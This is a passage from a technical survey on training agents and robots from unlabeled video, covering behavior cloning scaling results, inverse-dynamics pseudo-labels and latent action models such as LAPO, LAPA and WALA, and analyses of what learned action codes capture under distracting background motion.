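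Park and Levine considered three possible explanations. The first was that their loss measured the wrong thing. The squared error of the actions tracked success better, but it leveled off while success was still rising. The second was that the network was too small, but one four times as large showed the same effect of extra data. The third, which they left for later tests, was that memorizing the demonstrations might help a robot stay close to movements that worked. These findings don't apply directly to VPT, whose loss on held-out web videos never rose, but they show that loss can rise while play stays steady, even when the source of the data doesn't change.

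In other games, the loss has predicted performance better. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) found that a lower loss generally meant a higher score for policies trained to imitate expert policies in Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack. Those games give points often, so many of the agent's actions affect the score. Making a crafting table in Minecraft depends on a few rare actions, which barely affect the average loss over all frames. Suppose a person opens the inventory in one frame out of 1,000 and the policy does so in one out of 2,000. The policy has half as many chances to craft, but the mistake adds only 0.0002 to the average loss per frame.

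Yue and colleagues describe a similar failure in the shooting game Quake. In one maze, the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without a text instruction, their policy often failed to finish the maze because it missed a button. They point out that walking past a button differs only slightly from what the demonstrators did. When they gave the policy the instruction "press the red button," its success rate rose substantially.

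### More data and larger networks

VPT's policies became more capable with more video. Baker and colleagues trained them on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours, and only those trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on house building, only the policy trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. But that policy also had seven times as many weights as the others, so the extra data may not be the only reason it did better.

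Yue and colleagues varied data and size separately. They recorded more than 8,300 hours of experienced players in many 3D games, then trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights on different fractions of a 7,000-hour subset. For the largest network, the loss on test data followed a power law:

L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336,

where D is the number of frames. The loss here is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, a measure on which 1 means perfect prediction. The constant 1.111 is the estimated floor for this network with unlimited data, and it includes whatever is unpredictable about the players themselves. Each doubling of the data removes about 15 percent of the loss above the floor, so halving that part takes about 19 times as much data.

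The best way to divide computing power between a larger network and more data depends on the policy's design. According to *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), data should grow much faster than the network if the policy first converts each image into a series of tokens, the units the network processes. The network should grow faster than the data if the policy uses a convolutional image network. These recommendations are meant to reduce the loss, but VPT shows that a lower loss does not always mean better play.

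Yue and colleagues found that larger networks played better. Evaluators who didn't know which network they were watching counted problems such as hitting walls, standing idle and moving in ways no person would, and they consistently preferred the larger networks. In a simple hovercraft race, the average lap time fell from 41.1 seconds for the smallest network to 36.8 for the largest, but scores in a simple shooting game hardly differed.

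Size and data also affected what the policy based its actions on. Unlike VPT's policy, P2P receives its own past actions as input. Yue and colleagues found that this makes it hold keys down for several frames before switching, as people do. But at 20 frames a second, the next action is usually the same as the last, so a policy can predict well by repeating the last action and ignoring the screen. They compare this to a driver who has learned to brake whenever the brake light is on, because the two nearly always go together, even though the light is not a reason to brake.

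To test for this habit, the researchers replaced about half of the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the past actions unchanged. They then measured the KL divergence between the policy's outputs before and after the change. A policy that only repeated its past actions would score zero. Scores rose with the size of the network and, except in the smallest datasets, with the amount of data. They also kept rising after the loss on test data had started to get worse, which may be one way a policy can improve while its loss worsens. A high score doesn't guarantee that a policy acts well, though, because it could react strongly to the wrong part of the picture.

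Magne and colleagues tested how much behavior cloning on many games helps with a new one. They pretrained NitroGen on all the games but one, fine-tuned it on the remaining game, and compared it with a network trained only on that game with the same data and computing power. In a 3D action role-playing game with 30 hours of data, pretraining raised the success rate, relative to the other network's, by 52 percent in combat and 25 percent in navigation, but by only 5 percent in tasks specific to that game.

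Large collections of recorded actions are also becoming more common, at least for games. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 hours from 42 games with keyboard and mouse actions in *AceAction-5M*, using their own players and earlier datasets, including VPT's and P2P's. They have not trained a policy on it. General Intuition trains on clips from the sharing site Medal, where users upload billions of them with the actions attached, according to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*. The article reports no scaling results, so we can't tell from it whether the power law continues at that size.

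### FDM-1's policy for computer use

Standard Intelligence trained FDM-1 on part of its 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings, using the actions its labeler had recovered. The policy predicts the next action from earlier frames and actions. Each key press, key release and scroll is a separate token. Horizontal and vertical mouse movements are each sorted into one of 49 bins, compared with 11 in VPT. With every mouse movement, the policy also predicts where the next click will land, which helps it move the pointer accurately.

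FDM-1 differs from VPT mainly in how much of the past its policy can use. Standard Intelligence says VPT's context is six seconds, whereas FDM-1's video encoder compresses about an hour and 40 minutes of video, at 30 frames a second, into a million tokens.

Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on inferred actions with policies trained on its contractors' recorded actions, running each version 5,000 times per task. The policies trained on inferred actions did better at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating on-screen controls. They also improved on typing and verbal memory, but more slowly than the policies trained on recorded actions. Standard Intelligence attributes the slower improvement to noise in the labels. Typing is especially sensitive to such noise because errors add up over many keystrokes. A policy that gets 98 percent of its keys right would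 type a 50-character sentence without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time.

These results don't show that inferred labels are as accurate as recorded ones, even for the mouse. There are far more inferred actions than recorded ones, and the runs on recorded actions ended early because the policies began to repeat their training data. More varied video could raise the success rate even if the labeler kept making the same errors.

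The driving test differed most from the training data. Standard Intelligence fine-tuned FDM-1 on less than an hour of driving, and the policy then steered a real car through turns around a block in San Francisco by pressing arrow keys in a web page. At the start of fine-tuning, it predicted the driver's keypress with 50 percent accuracy, choosing between left, right and no key. A network with the same video encoder but no training on computer use started lower and improved more slowly, so training on screen recordings helped. FDM-1's starting accuracy was above the 33 percent expected from random guessing, but always predicting "no key" would have scored higher if the driver pressed no key more than half of the time.

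## Learning an action code when no action labels exist

A labeler must be trained on recorded actions, but it isn't obvious what set of actions to record for a video of a person folding a towel. A latent action model learns its own action codes and needs real actions only at the end.

### Three stages of training

LAPO, the method of Schmidt and Jiang, has three stages that most later systems follow in some form. In the first stage, an inverse model I and a forward model F train together on raw video:

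zₜ = I(oₜ₋₁, oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

ôₜ₊₁ = F(oₜ₋₁, oₜ, zₜ)

The loss is ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖², the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one. Only the inverse model receives the later frame, so the forward model can get information from that frame only through the code zₜ.

The trained inverse model then assigns a code zₜ to every transition in the videos, and a policy π learns to predict that code from the current frame oₜ alone. This stage is behavioral cloning with codes in place of actions, and its loss is ‖π(oₜ) − zₜ‖².

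The last stage trains a decoder d to turn codes into real controls, using a small set of transitions with recorded actions. The agent then takes the action d(π(oₜ)). If the agent can play the game, its own play provides the labeled transitions, and reinforcement learning can improve the policy at the same time.

Suppose a player in a maze game presses the right arrow key and the character moves one square to the right. The video shows the frames before and after the move but not the keypress. The inverse model turns the change between them into a pair of numbers, say (0.9, 0.2). LAPO then applies vector quantization, which replaces the pair with the nearest entry in a list of fixed length. If the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the squared distances are 0.05, 1.45, 3.65 and 2.25, so the code becomes (1, 0). The forward model receives this code and the earlier frames, and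 must predict the frame in which the character is one square further to the right. No label assigns (1, 0) to that move, so another training run might use (0, −1) for it.

The policy then learns to output (1, 0) from only the frame before the move. The decoder trains on labeled transitions, and most of those with code (1, 0) have "right arrow" as the recorded action, so the decoder learns to map that code to the right arrow key.

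Schmidt and Jiang point out that LAPO models the visible effects of actions, not the actions themselves. A learned code is therefore no better than a pseudo-label at recovering a keypress that changed nothing on the screen.

### Why the code must be small

The code must be too small to hold a whole frame. Otherwise, the inverse model could copy the next frame into the code and the forward model could copy it out, predicting the frame perfectly without the code representing an action. Because the forward model already has the current frame, the best use of a small code is to describe what changed. In a game without randomness, the player's action is one of the shortest descriptions of that change.

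Vector quantization limits how much information an action code can carry. Genie, the playable-world model from 2024, has eight codes, so each transition gets at most 3 bits. LAPA, a robot method from Ye and colleagues, describes each change with four entries from a list of eight, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible codes, or at most 12 bits. LAPO uses eight entries from lists of 64, for at most 48 bits. By comparison, an uncompressed 64-by-64-pixel color image takes about 98,000 bits.

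Choosing the nearest entry interferes with training, which works by small adjustments. A small change in the inverse model's output usually leads to the same entry, so the loss doesn't change and can't be used to determine which way to adjust. The standard solution is to compute the adjustments as if the output had not been replaced by an entry.

When Schmidt and Jiang removed quantization from LAPO, the forward model predicted frames much better, but the resulting agents learned to play less well. Low prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a code is useful. A code can also be too small. Ye and colleagues found that enlarging LAPA's code improved robot performance, though they expect the gains to stop or reverse beyond some size.

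### Early results in games and robotics

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 Procgen games, using about 8 million frames of play by trained agents rather than people. After 4 million frames of practice with rewards, LAPO's agents matched these demonstrators on average, while agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 44 percent of the demonstrators' level. In nine games, reward training took LAPO's agents past the demonstrators.

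Without any practice, a decoder trained on fewer than 256 labeled transitions did as well as an agent trained from scratch for 4 million frames. Adding more labels eventually stopped helping. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because their decoder receives the code but not the frame, and the same code can stand for different keys in different situations.

The older method of Edwards and colleagues corrects only the code whose prediction comes closest, and it failed in several Procgen games. A code that starts with slightly better predictions gets most of the training, so its predictions improve further and are closest even more often, until the model uses only a few codes.

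LAPA's policy is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. It learns to predict the code from the current image and a written instruction. Ye and colleagues then replace the layer that outputs codes with a new one that outputs robot movements, and fine-tune the network on labeled robot data.

They compared this with pseudo-labels in a simulation where a robot arm pushes blocks around a table. Each policy in the table below had 1,000 labeled demonstrations from the simulator. For pretraining, it had either 181,000 videos from the same simulator or about 440,000 videos of a real robot.

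| Pretraining | Success after simulator videos | Success after real-robot videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Pseudo-labels from an inverse dynamics model | 44.0% | 18.0% |
| Latent actions (LAPA) | 62.0% | 33.6% |
| Recorded actions for every video | 77.0% | 64.8% |

The labeler was trained only on simulator data, and its labels for real-robot videos barely helped. LAPA learned its codes from those videos, so it didn't have this problem. Its advantage shrank when more labels were available. With 7,000 labeled demonstrations of one type of task, the policy pretrained on pseudo-labels did slightly worse than LAPA on familiar objects (72.0 against 73.2 percent) and better on new ones (60.8 against 54.8 percent).

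Ye and colleagues also pretrained LAPA on human video alone, using 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects. They then fine-tuned it on 450 labeled demonstrations from a real robot arm and tested it on knocking objects over, covering them with a towel, and putting them in a sink. With partial credit for incomplete attempts, it scored 34.0 percent, compared with 21.2 percent without pretraining. OpenVLA, a policy of similar size pretrained on 60,000 recorded demonstrations from a different robot, scored 30.8 percent. The 3.2-point difference between LAPA and OpenVLA is equivalent to less than two full successes in 54 attempts, which suggests that they did about equally well.

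The subject of the videos also mattered. The human clips included 6,655 of people knocking things over, while the robot dataset had two such demonstrations. The robot dataset had more than three times as many examples of picking up and placing objects as the human clips did, and on that task the policy trained on human video did much worse than those trained on robot data.

### Newer designs

LAPA now scores well below newer systems on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. *ReLAP* (Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues, 2026) lists an average success rate of 65.7 percent for LAPA and 97.9 percent for its own method, and *GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reaches 98.5 percent. The newer systems also have different base networks and training data, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of the codes alone. LIBERO is also a forgiving test that is nearly solved. When Praveen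 and colleagues ran their policy on altered versions of the tasks, success fell to 70.0 percent overall and to 20.5 percent when the camera had moved.

#### Discrete or continuous codes

Many recent systems use continuous codes, which are short lists of numbers that can take any value. ReLAP's code has 16 numbers per transition. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LAPT-Scale*, use 32. A few unrestricted numbers could still carry a great deal of information in their decimal places, so both methods make the code noisy and add a penalty to the loss:

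β D(q(z | oₜ, oₜ₊₁) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here q is the bell curve from which the inverse model draws the code, N(0, I) is a standard bell curve that doesn't depend on the video, and D is the KL divergence. Its average is an upper limit on the information that the code carries about the frames. Raising β therefore gradually reduces that information, whereas in vector quantization the length of the list sets a fixed limit.

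Xiang and colleagues trained discrete and continuous codes on human video and tested how well a simple classifier could recognize the person's action from each. The classifier was right 23.2 percent of the time with discrete codes and 67.5 percent with continuous ones. This comparison did not test robots trained on the codes, and LAPO's agents did better with discrete codes. Both results may be right for their own settings, since a Procgen player chooses from a handful of keys, while a hand can move by any amount in any direction.

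Continuous codes make cloning harder when people act differently in the same situation. If half of the players at a junction go right, with code (1, 0), and half go left, with code (−1, 0), a policy trained on squared error learns to output the average, (0, 0), which matches neither choice. With discrete codes, as in LAPA, a policy can give each choice a probability of 0.5. Xiang et al. and Xie et al. keep continuous codes but train their policies with flow matching, in which a network learns to transform random noise into a code, so different noise can lead to different choices.

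#### Pixels, features and motion

A hand and the object it holds often fill only a small part of the picture, so a loss on pixels depends mostly on the background. A model can instead predict features, the numbers a pretrained image network computes to represent a picture. ReLAP predicts the features of a frozen video network and does not generate frames.

Xie and colleagues tested both options with the same frozen network, which had been trained to recover the three-dimensional shape of a scene. A classifier recognized actions from the codes with 66.6 percent accuracy when the model predicted features, and 68.8 percent when it turned the predicted features into pixels. They then added a loss based on another network's estimates of how points in the scene had moved. Accuracy rose to 71.2 percent, and the average error in reading robot movements from the code fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

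Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on a finished policy, using hard simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. With a pixel loss and the KL penalty alone, the policy succeeded 74.2 percent of the time. Adding losses for image features, visual similarity and motion raised this to 89.3 percent, but without the motion loss it was only 77.8 percent. The accuracy of the predicted images hardly differed. In both studies, information about motion made more difference than the choice between pixels and features.

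*WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by encoding and predicting only the changes in image features and depth, so its code should be less likely to store the unchanging scene. The code is far larger than the others, at 32 tokens of 1,024 numbers each.

#### Sequences and skills

LAPO and LAPA learn each code from a single change. ReLAP trains on four changes in a row, 0.4 seconds apart:

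f̂ₜ₊₁ = F(f̂ₜ, zₜ), starting from f̂₀ = f₀,

where f stands for the features of a frame and f̂ for their predicted values. After the first step, the forward model has to continue from its own predictions. If the code for reaching puts the gripper slightly to one side of a cup, the prediction for the grasp will also be wrong, and that later error helps correct the code for reaching. Praveen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the four codes raised the prediction error by only 2.5 to 4 percent. They did not compare ReLAP with a version trained on single steps, so the contribution of this design to its success rate is unknown.

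*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (Kim, Pinto and Kim, 2026) groups codes into longer skills. Its method, HiLAM, trains a network to predict the next code in a sequence produced by an existing latent action model. The network starts a new segment wherever its representations of neighboring codes differ enough. In one robot video, the segments matched moving toward a bowl, picking it up, and carrying it to its destination. A high-level policy then learns to choose a skill based on the image and instruction, and a low-level policy learns to carry it out.

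On LIBERO's longest tasks, HiLAM succeeded 94 percent of the time. With a tenth of the labeled demonstrations, it reached 45 percent, compared with 23 percent for an ordinary policy without pretraining. Most of the improvement seems to come from the codes rather than the hierarchy. With all the demonstrations, an ordinary policy pretrained on the same human videos, with latent actions but no skills, reached 91 percent, while the hierarchical policy without pretraining reached 67 percent.

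The table below compares the main designs. Zheng and colleagues distinguish codes that remain part of the control system from codes used only as training targets. This difference also affects whether anyone can monitor an agent through the codes.

| Method | Code | What the forward model predicts | Role of the code when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO, Schmidt and Jiang | 8 entries from lists of 64 | Next frame | Decoder turns it into a control |
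| Genie | 1 of 8 codes | Next frame | A person chooses it |
| LAPA, Ye and colleagues | 4 entries from a list of 8 | Later frame | None |
| LAPT-Scale, Xiang and colleagues | 32 numbers | Next frame, with feature and motion losses | None |
| ReLAP, Praveen and colleagues | 16 numbers per step | Features over four steps | None |
| GeoLAM, Xie and colleagues | 4 tokens, each squeezed to 32 numbers | Later frame, with a separate motion loss | Policy generates it together with the movements |
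| HiLAM, Kim and colleagues | Skills made from another model's codes | Later frame | Skill guides the low-level policy |
| WALA, Liu and colleagues | 32 tokens of 1,024 numbers | Changes in features and depth | Policy's own version is the only input for choosing movements |

### More human video, better robots

LAPT-Scale provides the clearest evidence that more human video improves a real robot. Xiang and colleagues trained their latent action model on 23,300 hours of first-person video. They used it to assign codes to 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 hours of cleaned video, and pretrained a policy on each amount. They then trained every policy on the same 250 hours of robot data, followed by demonstrations of the test tasks.

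Average success on three tasks, involving a mouse pad, headphones and a cup, rose from 55.0 percent without human video to 63.3 percent with 1,000 hours of it, 80.0 percent with 3,000 and 85.0 percent with 5,000. Giving the policy trained without human video extra robot training to match the computing time didn't help, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain.

Each figure comes from 60 trials on one model of robot. Successes rose by 13 in total, from 38 to 51, and only three of those came in the step from 3,000 to 5,000 hours. If the trials were independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the total rise would run from 7 to 37 percentage points. It is fairly certain that success increases with more hours, but the shape of the curve remains uncertain.

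The result also doesn't predict how well training on web video would work, because more than half of the cleaned video was the team's own, recorded partly to cover activities and camera angles relevant to the robot. The 1,000-hour policy benefited from a latent action model trained on all 23,300 hours. Like VPT's filter for idle frames, the cleaning cut out many human pauses, because it removed long still periods and clips without visible hands.

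Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with pseudo-labels based on estimated hand movements. The success rate rose between 1,000 and 3,000 hours of human video but fell back to 55.0 percent with 5,000 hours, no better than with none. They suspect hand-tracking errors, which can occur when the camera moves or an object hides the fingers.

### When the robot has a different body

In a Procgen game, the player in the video and the agent have the same controls, so the decoder only has to map codes to keys. A human hand has five fingers, but many robots have a gripper that can only open and close. If a code describes a thumb sliding along a pen, the gripper may have no movement that produces the same change. The code may also describe the motion of a camera on the person's head, for which a fixed robot arm has no control. Xiang and colleagues note that the codes are not guaranteed to match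 the joints a robot can move independently.

The last stage therefore has to both translate and teach the robot its own way of getting the result that the person got by hand. The robot learns this from robot data, such as LAPA's 450 demonstrations and LAPT-Scale's 250 hours.

Action codes learned from human video can also describe robot actions. Xie and colleagues trained GeoLAM's code on 19,860 hours of human video and no robot video, then used it to assign codes to robot demonstrations. After training on 100 demonstrations of placing a bowl on a plate, their policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, the same as Fast-WAM, a similar policy without latent actions. With a new bowl or a changed background, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while Fast-WAM succeeded in 13.

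Liu and colleagues train on human and robot data together instead of one after the other. For each example, WALA's loss is

m L(action) + λ₁ L(code) + λ₂ L(prediction),

where m is 1 for a robot demonstration and 0 for a human video. The code and prediction losses apply to both, and only robot demonstrations teach the policy how to move. The policy chooses each movement from its latent actions alone, so what it learns from human video feeds directly into control.

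In one test, the robot had learned other tasks but had no demonstrations of the target task. Adding 150 human videos of the target task raised its successes from 9 to 24 out of 30 at picking up and placing bread, from 4 to 15 at opening a cabinet, and from 0 to 8 at putting two apples on a plate. Liu and colleagues think that the videos taught the robot how to handle the new objects and that it reused movements it already knew. If they are right, a robot that had never learned to twist its wrist would not learn to from videos of people opening jars.

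Hands with many joints are a harder case. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) list 11 latent-action methods in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, and only three have results on robot hands with fingers. They consider it an open question whether such compressed codes can represent finger movements in enough detail.

The difference in bodies also limits what "human-like" can mean for a robot. The KL divergence compares probabilities over a shared set of actions, but a person's finger movements and a gripper's motor commands are different sets. A comparison would have to use the codes or the effects on objects, such as which cup the robot picks up and where the cup ends up. By that standard, a robot could match the people in the videos even if it moved in a way no person could.

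## What the learned action codes contain

A latent action model is trained only to reconstruct the next frame, so the best code is the one that most reduces the reconstruction error. If a cow walks past while a player is cutting a tree, a small code may have room for only one of the two changes. Researchers call the cow's movement exogenous change because the player did not cause it.

### Why the code keeps the largest changes

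Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what the code contains when both models are linear, so that they only multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add the results. A frame o is a list of numbers, and the next frame is

o′ = o + q + ε,

where q is the effect of the action and ε is the exogenous change. The inverse model computes the code z = Co + Do′, and the forward model predicts ô′ = Ao + Bz. Training adjusts the matrices A, B, C and D. Substituting for z and o′ gives the prediction error:

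ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I)o + (BD − I)(q + ε),

where I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. Setting A = I − BC − BD removes the first term. If the changes are uncorrelated with the present frame, this is also the best choice, and the loss becomes the average of

‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖².

The product BD can pass on only as many independent directions of change as the code has numbers. The loss is lowest when BD keeps the directions in which q + ε varies most and drops the rest. This is principal component analysis of the changes between frames. The action's effect and the exogenous change appear in the loss only as a sum, so nothing in training favors one over the other.

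Suppose a frame consists of two numbers, the positions of the player and the cow, and the code is a single number. The player's and cow's movements are independent, with variances 1 and 4. If the code records only the player's movement, the forward model can't predict the cow's, and its average squared error is 4. If the code records only the cow's movement, the error is 1. If the code is the sum of the two movements, the best prediction assigns four fifths of it to the cow and the rest to the player, and the error is 1.6. No mixture does better than recording the cow alone, so the learned code contains nothing about the player's movement, and an action decoder could not recover that movement from the code with any amount of labeled data.

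With a cow variance of 0.25, the code would record the player instead, and a code of two numbers would hold both movements. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight-dimensional actions and eight-dimensional exogenous change. When the exogenous change had four times the variance of the action's effect, the code recorded the exogenous change first, and no code size captured the action alone. Noise spread evenly over the whole frame, such as camera sensor noise, did little harm because it adds the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change which directions vary most.

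In real video, each pixel adds to the variance, so leaves moving in the background can easily contribute more than a hand that fills 2 percent of the picture.

The linear solution also allows the code to contain parts of the present frame, because the forward model can subtract them through A. Some systems prevent this by giving the inverse and forward models different random crops of the frames. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, a similar random shift makes C equal to −D, so the code becomes D(q + ε) and depends only on the change.

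Their calculation assumes that actions don't depend on the current frame, but people's actions do. If a player always turns left at a certain junction, the forward model can learn this habit and generate the left turn without the code. In the simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less information the code contained about the action. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on more varied behavior. The effect is awkward for a behavior prior because the code needs to contain the least information about people's most reliable habits.

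### Copying from the next frame

A code too small to hold the whole next frame can still hold part of it instead of a description of the action. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved that in the linear case every code that minimizes the loss contains some information about the next frame's exogenous state. They assume that the action's effect and the exogenous change add up, as above, and that the exogenous part of the scene evolves independently of the actor and varies in every direction of the frame.

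The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best code contained no information about the next frame's background. In the part of the prediction that the code controls, the forward model's error would then be at least the background's variance. An inverse model that copied this part of the next frame into the code would reduce that error to zero and leave the rest of the error unchanged, so the original code was not the best.

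This result holds even when the background hardly changes, so it doesn't show how much harm the leak does. A code can leak a little and still record the action well, as in the simulations with weak noise. When Lee and colleagues made the exogenous state change more often in their own simulations, the leak grew and the code recorded the action less well.

They also tested for leakage in LAPA, the robot method described earlier, whose networks are nonlinear. They paired videos of a robot arm with edited copies in which a different robot makes the same movements. The inverse model received the present frame from the original video and the next frame from the copy. The forward model then received the resulting code and the original present frame. If the code held only the movement, the forward model would have drawn the original robot in its new position, but it drew something much closer to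 the other robot.

Lee and colleagues measured the match in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. Compared with an ordinary prediction, the swap lowered the match with the true next frame by 7.3 decibels, which means the squared error was roughly 5.4 times as large. The match with the swapped-in frame was only 1.9 decibels lower than that of the model's ordinary prediction for the edited video. The unfamiliar look of the edited videos explains little of the 7.3-decibel drop, because ordinary predictions were only 1.4 decibels worse on them than on the originals.

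LAPA's code can therefore contain the robot's appearance, and its forward model uses that information. It is less clear how much of the code this information takes up in normal use, since a robot in an ordinary video doesn't change its body between two frames.

### When a code can match the true actions

Sometimes a video doesn't show whether an action caused a change, and a better training method can't fix that. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. Someone off camera may be using a remote control, or the television may be broken.

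Suppose frame 1 and frame 2 each follow the present frame half of the time. The person might choose between two actions with equal probability, with each action always leading to its own frame. Or the person might choose in the same way, but the first action leads to frame 1 three quarters of the time and the second leads to frame 1 one quarter of the time. Frame 1 still follows with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, so even unlimited video of this kind fits both explanations equally well.

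Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved that a model like LAPO can recover the true actions if chance plays no part in what follows an action. His model has discrete codes, at least as many as there are actions, and a penalty that pushes the inverse model to choose one code with certainty. With unlimited data, each action gets its own code, with the same meaning everywhere, if four conditions hold:

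- The next frame depends only on the present frame and the action, and it changes smoothly with the present frame.
- Different actions always have different visible effects.
- The situations in which people take a given action form one connected region.
- For any two actions, those regions overlap.

The third condition ensures that a code has the same meaning throughout. If players turned left only in two separate rooms, code 1 could mean left in one room and right in the other. The fourth rules out a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, because the forward model could ignore the code. Ordinary screen recordings violate the first two conditions. A wandering cow makes the next frame depend on more than the action, and a keypress that changes nothing looks the same as no keypress.

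Schur's own theorem allows chance events but requires videos from several people, each labeled with who made it. For person e, the probability of the next frame is

p(o′ | o, e) = Σ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. The television responds to the remote in the same way for everyone, so if channels change more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be causing the difference. Schur proves that sufficiently different people make it possible to recover the actions and their effects, up to the names of the actions. A small amount of labeled data then supplies the names.

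"Sufficiently different" is a strong requirement. With two actions, it means that in every situation one person always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Suppose the channel changes 10 percent of the time for one viewer and 80 percent for another. Schur's method picks the least extreme actions that fit the data, so it would find one action that changes the channel 10 percent of the time and another that changes it 80 percent of the time. But if pressing the button always works and the television never changes by itself, the true rates are 0 and 100 percent. The theorem also requires that a person's identity affect the next frame only through the action. Web videos often violate this condition because players have their own graphics settings and screen layouts.

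### How well the remedies work

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested LAPO on simulated bodies that run, hop and walk in front of moving videos, while the camera shakes and the bodies change color. LAPO's codes were so poor that cloning only the few labeled recordings worked better. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) used the same kind of test and found that moving backgrounds cut LAPO's performance by a factor of 2.7, and all the distractions together by a factor of 4.4.

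Nikulin and colleagues first tried to improve the codes without labels. They compared frames up to ten steps apart, predicted features instead of pixels, altered the training images at random, and enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. They also removed quantization, which had hurt the codes even on clean video. Together, these changes made the error about eight times lower when a simple linear model predicted the true action from the code. But agents trained on the new codes improved by at most a factor of two and did only slightly better than cloning the labeled recordings. A larger code has room for both the action and the background, so the linear model can find the action in it, but the policy has to learn to predict the whole code, including the background.

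#### Action labels

Labels helped much more. Developers already need some labeled recordings to train the action decoder. Nikulin and colleagues also used these recordings earlier, while learning the codes, by training the codes to predict the true actions. With labels for 2.5 percent of the data, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, and the agents reached 44 percent of the score of a policy cloned from fully labeled data.

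The benefit did not carry over to a new body. When the codes came mostly from videos of three bodies and the agent had to control a fourth, using the labels early still helped, but the agent did no better than one trained from scratch to clone the fourth body's labeled recordings.

#### Visual features and multiple views

Lee and colleagues retrained LAPA's latent action model on videos of a real robot arm and measured how well a linear model could predict the arm's movement from the code. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The error was 0.42 with ordinary training and 0.32 when the model used features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network that reacts less to background details. Action labels reduced it to 0.12. No version could recover the arm's rotation or the opening and closing of its gripper.

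Another remedy is to film the same event with two cameras. *MVP-LAM* (2026) uses the code from one camera's video to predict the next frame of the other's. Anything in the code that applies only to the first camera, such as its shaking, makes this prediction worse. Lee and colleagues tried the same idea with paired versions of their robot videos, but the error fell only to 0.36. All three remedies passed the frame-swap test, with predictions 3.2 to 4.0 decibels closer to the true frame than to the swapped one. Stopping the leak is therefore not enough to make the code a good record of the action. A second camera also can't remove unrelated motion that both cameras film, such as a cow walking past, and few web videos come with a second angle.

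#### Segmentation and optical flow

If the actor occupies a known part of the picture, the model can ignore the rest. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) presents MaskLAM, which uses an existing segmentation network to mark the actor's pixels and counts only those pixels in the loss. The inverse model still receives the whole picture. MaskLAM needs no action labels while it learns the codes, but someone has to draw a box around the actor in the first frame.

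Optical flow is an estimate of how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. *LAOF* (Bu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained the code to predict the actor's optical flow as well as the next frame. On the LIBERO robot tasks, where the background doesn't move, this raised LAPO's success rate by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Using action labels for 1 percent of the data instead raised it by 8.7 points, and using both raised it by 11.5. In four Procgen games, optical flow helped more than the labels did. Its benefit faded once more than 10 percent of the data had labels, and with full labels it hurt performance in two of the games.

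Fechner and colleagues compared these methods on video with distractions. The scores below are relative to the expert that made the recordings, and the error is for the simulated bodies.

| Remedy | Error in reading the action | Score, simulated bodies | Success, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LAPO) | 0.51 | 0.08 | 64% |
| Optical flow (LAOF) | 0.51 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Separate codes for objects | 0.66 | 0.05 | 83% |
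| Segmentation (MaskLAM) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 83% |
| Action labels | 0.22 | 0.57 | 78% |

Optical flow did much worse here than in Bu and colleagues' own tests. Their method assumes a fixed camera, but the camera shakes in the tests with simulated bodies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the camera doesn't shake in the robot-arm tests. Segmentation worked well in both settings, and its codes showed the action almost as clearly as codes learned with action labels. Agents trained with labels still scored far higher on the simulated bodies, which again shows that a code can contain the action without producing an agent that acts well.

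Segmentation and optical flow suit a robot filmed by an external camera. In a first-person game, turning with the mouse moves the whole picture, so a loss limited to the player's visible hand would discard most of the evidence of the turn. On a computer desktop, a keypress can change any part of the screen. Action labels are the most widely applicable of these remedies because they don't depend on where the effect appears, but they require the labeling that latent actions were meant to avoid.

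Newer designs still look for a solution without labels. *Relation Before Action* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2026) first describes how the elements of a scene have moved relative to one another, then compresses that description into an action code. Changes that the action did not cause can also alter these relations, so the compression step still has to separate those changes from the action's effects.

### What a policy learns from these codes

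In the example with the one-number code, a policy that learns to predict the code learns where the cow will go. The policy's loss can fall steadily while it learns nothing about the player. An action decoder could then do no better than ignore the code and choose each action as often as people choose it overall.

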